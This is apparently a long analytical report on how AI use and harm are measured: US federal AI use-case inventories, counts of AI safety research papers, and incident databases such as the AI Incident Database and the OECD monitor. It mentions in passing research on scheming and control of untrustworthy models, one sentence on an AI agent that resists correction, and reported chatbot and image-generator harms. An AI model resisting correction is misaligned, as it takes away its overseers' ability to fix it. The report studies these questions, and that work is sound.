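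*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) counts 710 entries in the inventory for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Press reports give different figures for the 2025 increase. It is 105% in GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), 69% in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), and nearly 70% in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

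All of them have the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024. The 105% increase is calculated from an early 2024 total of 1,757 uses, compiled before some large departments had sent in their lists. OMB added late submissions as they arrived, and by 23 January 2025 its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) contained 2,133 uses. The Departments of Justice, Transportation and Education account for 360 of the 376 added uses. The 69% increase is the better figure because it compares the two more complete lists.

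Even 69% exaggerates the growth in use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI. It had started to list research and development projects that it previously left out. Without NASA, the rise across the government is 51%. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, NASA and the Department of Energy said that a clarified definition of research had reduced their totals for 2024. Energy's entries then rose from 79 to 340 in 2025. Anyone who used these totals to measure exposure would think that NASA's use of AI had shrunk and then grown more than twentyfold.

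Many entries describe AI that is not in use. Global Government Forum reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, about half. Agencies had retired roughly 9%, according to FedScoop, and most of the rest were still at the planning or development stage. A count of AI in use in the civilian government would therefore start from about 1,800, some of which are small trials.

The entries also vary widely in scale. One covers a Social Security Administration model that identifies disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly, while others cover research tools. Some tools have more than one entry. PATTERN, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, appears twice in 2025 because two parts of the Justice Department each listed it.

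### Uses outside the inventory

OMB exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems at other agencies, and most basic and applied research from the inventory. According to Brookings, the inventory also does not account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, deployed in other agencies. It does not cover state and local governments, so it would not have listed Michigan's MIDAS.

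Reweighting the 3,611 entries cannot account for these systems, some of which are probably among the most dangerous that any government runs. Not all of them appear to be narrow. According to *Wall Street Journal* reports cited by Brookings, the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the data company Palantir, to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

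The inventory also shows little about the most common general-purpose tools. OMB's guidance lets agencies report 20 everyday uses of AI collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports, generating code and transcribing meetings. Each agency certifies in a separate file that it uses commercial products for these tasks, and describes a use individually only if it is high-impact. OMB allows this because it would be impractical to write an entry for every employee who asks a chatbot to edit a memo.

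Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, therefore looks minor in one count and almost universal in another. GovExec found 102 use cases that run on Copilot, less than 3% of the total. In the separate file, Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named it. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. There are 24 such agencies, so at least 190,000 federal employees had access to one. An analyst who counts entries would give this activity very little weight.

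Das and colleagues also warn against reading too much into changes in the separate file. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Part of that rise is probably real, but agencies had to enter each use in 2024 and could answer yes once in 2025.

### Analytical, perceptual and generative AI

Castellacci sorted the 2025 federal inventory by type of technology. Of the uses he classified, 46.6% were analytical AI, which finds patterns in data and makes predictions from them, 16.5% were perceptual AI, which interprets images, and 36.9% were generative AI. Analytical and perceptual systems are usually narrow, so by this count narrow systems account for about 63% of the classified uses.

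The majority is less certain than it looks, because Castellacci could classify only 1,140 of the 3,611 uses. He needed to know each use's purpose, its technology and whether the agency had built or bought it, and agencies had answered the last question for only 44% of entries. He also left out uses that agencies labelled as natural language processing or as agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Such agents now mostly run on general-purpose models, and language processing may or may not be generative. If we assume nothing about the unclassified entries, generative AI could make up between 12% and 80% of the whole inventory.

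Castellacci applied the same scheme to 33 projects in a World Economic Forum collection, which draws mainly on private companies. Of these, 57% were analytical, 18% perceptual and 25% generative. The Forum chose the projects for their success, so they show that companies still do valuable things with older kinds of AI, but they are weak evidence of what is typical.

In the 11 agencies GAO reviewed, generative AI rose from 6% of AI uses in 2023 (32 of 571) to 25% in 2024 (282 of 1,110), accounting for 46% of the net increase in uses. GAO chose agencies that publicly reported having generative AI, so generative AI's share across the whole government was probably lower. Of the 282 generative AI uses in 2024, 159 were still in planning or development. The 6%, the 25% and Castellacci's 37% don't form a continuous series, because they cover different agencies and use different classifications.

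Where agencies use generative AI matters as much as how often. GAO found that 61% of the 282 generative AI uses were for internal support, such as improving written communications and finding information, while 9% were for health and medicine. The 2025 inventory shows a similar pattern. According to Das and colleagues, generative AI accounts for more than half of the entries on IT and on human resources, while older machine learning accounts for 70% of science entries and more than half of those on cybersecurity. Computer vision is most common in health and medicine, at 28% of entries, and in law enforcement, at 24%. In these fields, misreading a scan or a face can seriously harm someone.

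### High-impact uses

In the inventory, a use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies gave this label to 445 uses in 2025, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024 they had labeled 351 uses, or 16.5% of a smaller total, "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", two labels that the Trump administration merged into the new one.

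The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses, nearly half of the total. These include a call-centre voice bot and a system for summarising clinical data, a task for which hospitals now often use general-purpose models. High-impact AI is therefore not always narrow AI.

Agencies decide for themselves which uses get the label, and they aren't always consistent. PATTERN counted as rights-impacting in 2024. In 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, although both entries describe a score for the risk of reoffending. The Department of Veterans Affairs included one scanner model in the category but left out a related model with the same reported output.

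Das and colleagues matched inventory entries from 2024 and 2025. Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 44 were no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. Agencies moved 16 of these to a new category for uses that seem high-impact but turn out not to be, which requires a written justification. They moved the other 28 to the ordinary category, which requires none, and gave none for 18 of them. Brookings matched entries more strictly and found 32 such downgrades, but a similar share of uses kept their status, about 85% compared with 84% in the first analysis. Brookings also found eight uses that had become high-impact.

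A downgrade matters because agencies must report on testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses. The most common explanation for a downgrade was that the system's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that she considers this definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis, because a person usually makes the decision with the output as one input. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the process at all. Her test would cover many more systems, including those that only choose which files an official opens first.

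All 32 of the Justice Department's written justifications use the same sentence, which restates the definition, so a reader has no way to check whether the department's decisions were right.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages risk. This figure measures gaps in the record, and an agency can test a system thoroughly and still leave the field blank. Many of the gaps came from Veterans Affairs, which had 94 of the 102 deployed high-impact uses with nothing under potential impacts and left the question about staff training blank in every entry. Das and colleagues report that the department filled in its risk information for most uses after a deadline in April 2026 and moved the others to categories that did not require it. The 85% figure is therefore out of date, but the public still can't tell from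 OMB's consolidated file which blanks meant that nobody had done the work.

### Users and downloads

Measured by the number of people who knowingly use them, general-purpose models are far more widely used than narrow systems. No narrow system has an audience like ChatGPT's billion weekly users, because hardly anyone sets out to use one. A person whose bank checks each card payment for fraud does not think of themselves as a user of the fraud model, and no survey of AI users would count them.

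A fairer comparison would count everyone a system affects. Narrow systems would have much higher counts by that measure, since a single fraud model or spam filter can process the transactions or messages of tens of millions of people. But there is no total for narrow systems, and adding up individual firms' figures would count the same person many times. Without a total to compare it with, it is easy to give the figure of a billion ChatGPT users too much weight.

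Downloads give a partial view of the AI that developers build into their own products. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, publishes download counts, and small, older models have ranked high, such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT can't hold a conversation, but developers adapt it to jobs such as sorting messages or finding names in documents. Its popularity fits the idea that much embedded AI is modest, cheap and built for one purpose.

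Download counts are a poor measure of use, though. A company whose servers fetch a new copy of a model each time they start can generate thousands of downloads for one product, while another company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. The main models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't appear in the rankings because their makers don't offer them for download. The rankings can show which open models developers keep returning to, but not how much open models are used compared with closed ones.

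### Is most consequential AI narrow?

Many critics of the focus on chatbots believe that most consequential AI is narrow. Whether surveys and inventories support this view depends on what they count. Counts of use cases support it, strongly for UK finance in 2024 and more weakly for the federal government in 2025. Counts of users, or of staff with access to a tool, strongly suggest the opposite. Counts of firms can't settle the question, because the business surveys don't cover it.

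None of these units measures consequence, which would require counting decisions and weighting each by what it can do to a person. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of about 50 predictive uses suggests that narrow systems make a large share of decisions about credit, crime and welfare. But the list only covers types of use, so it doesn't show how many decisions each type makes or how the total compares with, for example, the medical and legal questions that people put to chatbots. The claim that most consequential AI is narrow is therefore a reasonable guess about formal decisions by institutions, but there is no good evidence that it holds for all the AI that affects people's lives.

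Narrow systems are also becoming less dominant among new uses of AI. In 2024, generative AI accounted for nearly half of the net growin use cases at the 11 agencies GAO reviewed, and this was before agencies gave chatbots to staff on the scale that Ueland described. Institutions tend to keep old scoring models for many years, so narrow systems may remain a majority of all use cases for some time after most new ones rely on general-purpose models. Agencies also no longer limit language tools to office chores. Veterans Affairs, for example, uses them for clinical summarisation.

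A researcher could get a better answer in an afternoon, at least for the civilian federal government. OMB's form records both the type of AI and whether the use is high-impact, and agencies named a technique in 99.3% of the 2025 entries. Cross-tabulating the two fields for deployed uses would show what share of high-impact AI is narrow. The result would reflect the agencies' uneven labelling, and it would be more convincing if the researcher repeated the analysis with the 44 downgraded uses added back.

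## What counts of research papers show about where safety work goes

Inventories give a rough count of AI in use, and publications give a rough measure of how much attention researchers give it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether safety research extends to AI in use outside the laboratory. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

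Their main source was OpenAlex, an open index of research. They took papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT", "BERT", "transformer" or "foundation model". They added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

To find the safety research, they first kept papers that used at least one of 23 terms, among them "safety", "bias", "privacy", "testing" and "control". About half the papers passed. They then used an OpenAI language model to screen the titles and abstracts of those papers, which ruled out most of them and left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, or 12% of the original total. The model also sorted the papers into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, policy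 and governance, the safety of AI agents, and risks after deployment. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit according to how many authors each institution had.

Strauss and colleagues found that company research clustered in testing and in alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. Both happen mostly before release. Recent work on ethics and bias came from universities. The researchers also searched by keyword for eight areas they consider risky once a model is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasive or flattering behaviour. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers touched any of them. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four papers in the whole collection were about the moderation and filtering that companies put around their models. Company papers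 averaged 78 citations each and university papers 22, so the companies' choice of subjects probably influences other researchers more.

The 4% is a share of all generative-AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues also report the proportion of papers in each area that they classed as safety research. Combining those proportions with the counts suggests that about a sixth of safety papers touched on one of the eight areas.

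The keyword searches are also imprecise. The medical search looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper about patients and diagnoses that used none of those words. It would also include a paper that tested a model on questions written by clinicians, even if nobody had used the model in a clinic. The papers don't divide cleanly into work before and after deployment either, since a check with two language models suggested that 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with AI in use. The collection also leaves out system cards, which are the reports companies publish alongside new models, and any monitoring that companies don't publish.

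Even so, a count with a different sample and method also found that few safety papers draw on AI in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI research treats harm to Black people, used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers the model confirmed as safety research, 94% relied on automated measurements, while 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits. The scarcity of evidence from AI in use is therefore well supported, although 4% is only a rough measure of it.

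Strauss and colleagues could not have detected neglect of narrow systems, because they sampled only papers on generative AI from 11 institutions. Their sample includes some studies of narrow systems that developers built on BERT or another transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. But it would normally have excluded a study of a fraud detector like Michigan's MIDAS, or of a sepsis score that uses regression, so the 1,178 papers don't show how much research exists on such systems.

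### How the definition of safety fixes the count

Other researchers have mapped more of the field, with different purposes and definitions of safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, set out to measure the divide between safety and ethics researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that safety research covers much more than preventing human extinction. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts both journal and conference articles in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

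Three more recent counts use only conference papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks "responsible AI", which includes privacy and fairness. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for research on how generative AI affects users' minds. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists, examines who writes and funds safety papers.

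| Mapping | Papers searched | How it identifies safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, then a language model | 6,442 papers: 45% safety, 46% ethics, the rest mixed |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two large research databases, to November 2023 | An AI term, plus "safe", "robust" or "align", plus a word about building, running or retiring a system; then human reading | 383 papers |
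| ETO | English-language research worldwide, 2018–2023 | A trained classifier with a "very broad definition" | About 45,000 articles, 2% of AI research |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2025 | Responsible-AI keywords | 1,521 papers, 641 of them on security and safety |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | A language model; highly capable systems only | 2,182 papers; share rose from 0.5% to 6.4% |
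| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 from three conferences, 2019–2026 | A language model; frontier AI and misalignment only | 2,328 papers; share rose from 0.3% to 8.3% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | About 18,000 from leading AI conferences, 2025 | Keywords | Over 2,000 papers, about 12% |

In 2025, safety's share of papers was 6.4% by one of these definitions and about 12% by another, though the conferences counted largely overlap. The two counts that rely on a language model and a frontier definition show similar growth, but this is partly because both were made with DeepSeek models and nearly the same classes of papers.

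Silva and Oduro show how much the definition of safety matters by comparing labels on the same papers. Their collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Silva and Oduro's first-stage classifier gave only 27% of these the same label. It put 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The reliability class is reserved for robustness, uncertainty and explanation in "narrow or deployed models". Any neglect of narrow systems in Silva and Oduro's safety papers therefore reflects a rule they set before counting. They acknowledge this and explain that they chose a narrow definition of safety because it matches the one in AI companies' safety frameworks.

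Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find nearly the opposite, also partly because of how they selected papers. The most common risk in their 383 papers is noise and outliers in data, a topic that a search for "robust" will often return. The least common is undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that resists correction. Many of the papers concern support vector machines, random forests and other methods that developers of narrow systems use. But they excluded any paper whose contribution was specific to one application and held no wider lesson, which removed much of the work on how these methods are used in particular settings.

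A medical journal paper that checks a sepsis alert against what happened to the patients would not appear in the conference counts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's databases might list it, but their reviewers would probably reject it as too specific. ETO is the only one of these sources likely to include it, and ETO's total is about 20 times Silva and Oduro's. A broad definition evidently covers work well beyond chatbots. In ETO's *AI safety*, which gives later figures for 2019 to 2024, the ten most prolific companies include Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

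ETO does not break down its total by type of system, though, and warns that its classifier produces some false positives. Its two releases also seem inconsistent. The first implies about 13,500 articles with American authors between 2018 and 2023, while the second gives 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, even though the field was growing fast. ETO probably changed its data or its classifier between releases, so the two figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

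Few academic safety papers focus on catastrophic risk. Of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed were about safety, only 28 were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy models. Nearly three quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave.

Research on chatbots also has gaps. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that, of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten were on threats to users' thinking or mental health and none were on the loss of skills through reliance on AI.

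### Research under other names

Critics say AI safety researchers neglect narrow systems. Defenders of the field reply that other specialists already study these systems, under names such as clinical validation, credit-model risk, vehicle safety and algorithmic fairness. If so, a count of "AI safety" papers measures how often researchers use that label rather than how much safety work they do.

The reply is largely right about fairness. Silva and Oduro confirmed 4,226 papers on AI ethics, almost twice as many as on safety. Of these, 883 were on allocative fairness, which concerns how systems share out things like loans and jobs. Stanford HAI counted 462 papers on fairness and bias at its six conferences in 2025. Anyone who counted only "safety" papers would miss all this work, much of which is relevant to the kinds of decisions narrow systems make.

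It is less accurate about systems in use. Only 4.8% of the ethics papers drew on deployed systems, which is six times the rate among safety papers but amounts to only about 200 papers in six years. Just 25 were mainly about public-sector AI, and 27 were mainly about surveillance and policing. Over two thirds of ethics papers relied on automated metrics, which often means the researchers tested an algorithm on a standard dataset. Such a paper may improve the mathematics of fair lending without showing how any lender treats its applicants.

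Vehicle research has long had its own literature, which by 2019 was large enough for a survey of work on how AI affects the safety of self-driving cars (*A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Clinical validation appears mostly in medical journals, and banks' own staff check many credit models in internal reports. Counts of papers at AI conferences leave out the journal articles, and no count of publications can include the banks' reports.

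The reply also applies to chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that academics elsewhere have paid considerable attention to deskilling and addiction, so their count of ten papers understates what researchers know about those harms.

A better test would start from systems instead of papers. A researcher could draw 100 narrow systems at random from a list such as the US federal inventory, search every literature for published evaluations of each one under any label, and then do the same for general-purpose models. If outsiders had examined most of the narrow systems in use, the reply would succeed and the label "AI safety" would hardly matter. If they had examined only five, the reply would fail, however many fairness papers had been published.

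A risk estimate can leave out a well-studied problem if the people making it never read the research. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The separation may be less severe than these figures imply, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both sides, and people can read work by researchers they have never written with.

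### Money and staff

Publication counts partly test Kasirzadeh's worry about crowding out. Silva and Oduro confirmed 318 ethics papers from 2020 and 1,213 from 2025. Over that period, ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of all accepted papers while safety grew from almost nothing. Safety research evidently did not replace ethics research at these conferences, but ethics might have grown faster without the competition. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

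Acknowledgements give some idea of who funds safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched roughly 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations and funders, and found a link in about 600. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in 120 papers, and the next most frequent philanthropic funder appears in ten. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

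These specialist organisations matter less than they did. They were linked to five of nine safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth came from researchers with no link to them. However, the search covered only a fixed list of safety organisations, so it doesn't show who paid for the other papers or what hospitals or research councils spend on checking medical software.

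Organisations that use AI also spend money on responsible AI. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders outside China about this spending. Among organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more. Most of those with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. The figures are self-reported, include legal services as well as technical work, and do not separate chatbots from scoring models.

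The report's chart shows that the share of organisations giving specialised AI governance roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%, though its summary says that such roles "grew 17%" in 2025. More organisations give that responsibility to information security (21%) or to risk or compliance departments (19%), and 5% give it to nobody. A census of AI safety researchers would therefore miss many of the people who oversee AI in use.

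Some security practitioners argue that more safety specialists should join organisations that deploy AI, because a model's developer cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use it. A hospital knows which patients its staff will use a tool on, and a company knows which files its AI agent can open. Older industries work this way. An airline runs its own safety department even though Boeing built the aircraft, and American regulators told banks in 2011 to manage the risk from the models they use, including those they bought.

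Others have good reasons to stay at the AI companies. Research on a model's inner workings requires access to it, and a repair to the model can reach every product built on it, whereas a specialist at one hospital protects only that hospital's patients. People trained on frontier models also may not be the right ones to send elsewhere. In the McKinsey survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, but an insurer that wants to know whether its claims model works may need a statistician who understands insurance more than an expert on AI scheming.

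The strongest argument for placing specialists inside deployers is access to data. Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to give vetted outsiders records of how their models behave in use, with legal protection for companies that share them. An employee of a deployer can examine its records of a narrow system without such a scheme. But the employer may keep the results private. Strauss and colleagues suspect AI companies of holding back findings that could hurt sales or invite lawsuits, and a hospital or an insurer has similar reasons to do so. Specialists inside these organisations could therefore prevent a good deal of harm without improving public estimates of the risk.

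## What incident databases contain and miss

Hospitals, insurers and AI companies rarely publish what goes wrong with their systems, so most public counts of harm from AI start with news reports. Three databases collect these reports. Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. Human curators also compile the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated service, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and offers it to policymakers as an evidence base.

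### How an event becomes an entry

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they come across, but some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. Editors group all the articles about an event under one entry. They accept alleged harms and near misses involving people, property or the environment, so an entry can rest on an unconfirmed accusation.

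The OECD monitor draws on a news service that clusters articles about the same event. Language models then classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI led, directly or indirectly, to one of a list of harms, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so if a newspaper reports a death in March and the family's lawsuit in June, the monitor may well record two incidents.

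AIAAIC's definition emphasizes timing more. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, quote it as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This easily covers a driverless-car crash, but it is a poor fit for a benefits formula that underpays people a little every month for years, at least until someone exposes the underpayment.

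Because of these rules, the number of entries is a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year. Using their software, they estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries that described whole platforms.

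### Why the counts disagree

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025, according to TechRound. The most likely reason for the difference is timing, because contributors keep adding events from a given year long after it ends.

The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total and more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. By mid-2026, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents.

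Duplication explains only part of this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* combined all three databases in September 2026, discarded OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to any harm, and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the two hand-built databases and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The cleaning therefore removed or merged at least a third of the monitor's incidents. But the 6,129 that remained were in neither hand-built database, so automated collection evidently finds many real events that volunteers miss.

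The gap also varies by subject. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The monitor holds about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database overall, but it supplied 24 times as many on this subject. Researchers who each used only one database could reach very different conclusions about how common such harms are, depending on which one they used.

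None of these totals takes account of how much AI people use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the growth of business spending on frontier AI in 2025 at more than 300%. Entries in the AI Incident Database grew by 55% in the same year. The apparent large improvement in safety per dollar is close to meaningless, because a large share of the entries concern fraudsters and pornographers whose tools are not part of business spending. Calculating a useful incident rate requires a measure of exposure to the specific harm being counted.

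### From driverless cars to deepfakes

Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AI Incident Database. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving all three combined, as Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for TIME. Reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Cybernews classed just over half of its incidents for 2025 (179 of 346) as deepfakes.

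These trends depend partly on a language model that classifies the entries by type of harm, and its makers have not fully validated it. Still, the change is too large for a few misclassified entries to explain.

Fame alone does not decide what gets into the database, as deepfakes show. Some do come from famous chatbots. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it. But more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reporters name Meta but cannot say which tool made the fake. Li and colleagues found that where they could identify the software behind fake nude images, its makers had built it on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, not on a frontier chatbot.

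Li and colleagues manually reviewed 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The output was text in 219 incidents (44%) and images, video, audio or a mixture in the rest. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, far more than any other cause. Most incidents harmed people or organizations that had never used the system, such as a woman whose face someone put into a pornographic video or a company that paid a scammer posing as an executive. When users were harmed, the most common cause was hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact.

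An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found almost the reverse. Most harms were unintentional, and the large majority fell on the person dealing directly with the system. Li and colleagues conclude that generative AI causes harm in a different way from older AI. That is plausible, since a blackmailer has no obvious use for a loan model. But the earlier team used language models to classify its cases, so some of the contrast may come from the difference in method. Some could also come from reporting, since Li and colleagues suspect that the press overreports deepfake impersonation because it is sensational and easy to understand.

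The databases therefore seem to favour visible harms from generative AI in general, rather than harms from chatbots in particular. Anyone can see a deepfake, a reporter can embed it in an article, and the victim usually knows that something false is circulating. A private conversation in which a chatbot gives a lonely person terrible advice is much harder to see, even though the chatbot may be the most famous AI product in the world.

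A changing mix of entries doesn't prove bias. Deepfake tools have become far better and easier to get, and there are surely many more deepfakes than in 2022. The evidence of bias is stronger where reports fall without any obvious reason for the harm to fall. Reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, according to Booth, while businesses and governments were adopting more AI. Lenders and employers may have made their systems fairer, but it seems at least as likely that reporters had moved on to newer stories.

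Incident databases do still include incidents involving narrow and embedded systems. In September 2026, the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database, number 1697, concerned a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California. He had reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. The story became public because he pleaded guilty.

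### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass through before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The losses compound, so several moderate filters can together remove nearly all events.

Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes. Suppose it wrongly refuses 10,000 loans, an invented figure.

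| Filter | What has to happen | Refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The applicant suspects that the refusal was wrong | 1,000 |
| Attribution | The applicant learns that a model was responsible | 100 |
| Recording | Papers or data that show the error survive | 50 |
| Disclosure | Someone takes the case to a reporter, regulator or court | 5 |
| Capture | The story reaches a database | 2 |
| Scope | The story fits the database's definition | 2 |

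If the two surviving stories concern the same lender, an editor would probably merge them, and 10,000 wrongful refusals would become a single entry.

Incident databases miss harms that the people affected can't detect. Someone who is refused a loan or falsely accused of fraud sees only their own case, which can't reveal a pattern. With loans, only the lender can look for one. Slow harms are also hard to detect. Li and colleagues mention the loss of critical thinking through reliance on generative AI, which builds up over months or years and can't be tied to a single date.

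Incident databases miss harms that people notice but don't attribute to AI. This happens even in insurance, where an insurer has examined the loss and often paid for it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that AI ranks second in Allianz's annual list of what businesses fear but does not make the top 20 in insurance claims. Allianz Commercial explains that claims handlers file many AI losses under cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability. Employees also use AI tools without approval, which makes it hard to trace losses to those tools. Michael Daum, who leads the company's AI claims centre, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but this is an informed guess from a company that sells insurance, and the claims data needed to test it don't yet exist.

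Harm is more likely to be recorded when the system leaves evidence with the victim. A chatbot user can take a screenshot, but the evidence against a scoring model sits in the lender's files, and the lender may delete it when it replaces the model. Social media preserves some complaints that would otherwise be lost. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies harms that people describe in online comments, has categories for harassment by automated debt collectors, wrongful account bans, and the lack of a human to appeal to. These complaints about automation inside ordinary services suggest that people do complain about embedded systems once they know a machine is involved.

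**Disclosure** depends on whether anyone who knows about a harm has a reason to reveal it. Companies have little incentive to publish faults they find in testing, and workers and students who use AI against the rules tend to hide it. Governments keep some terrorism-related cases secret. Lawsuits are an effective way to make harms public when someone can pay for them, so Mengesha and colleagues give cases of algorithmic bias that reach a court a moderate chance of inclusion.

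Incident databases depend on the newspapers their contributors read and the sources the OECD's news service covers, so they miss many harms outside the English-speaking world. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that contributors submit only some of what journalists cover.

Incident databases miss harms that fall outside their definitions. AIAAIC's definition requires a sudden event, which excludes gradual harms, and the OECD separates hazards from incidents. Scope also depends on what counts as AI, so a reporter who describes a scoring system as "a formula" or "a computer error" may unintentionally put it out of scope.

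An American school case shows how easily an embedded system's error can pass all six filters when it is dramatic. A weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues point out that the error was ordinary, and that the harm was severe because no person checked the alarm before the armed response. If a guard had looked in the bag and let the student go, the same mistake would have been unlikely to reach any database. The record therefore contains the worst consequences of that kind of false alarm but almost no information about how often false alarms occur.

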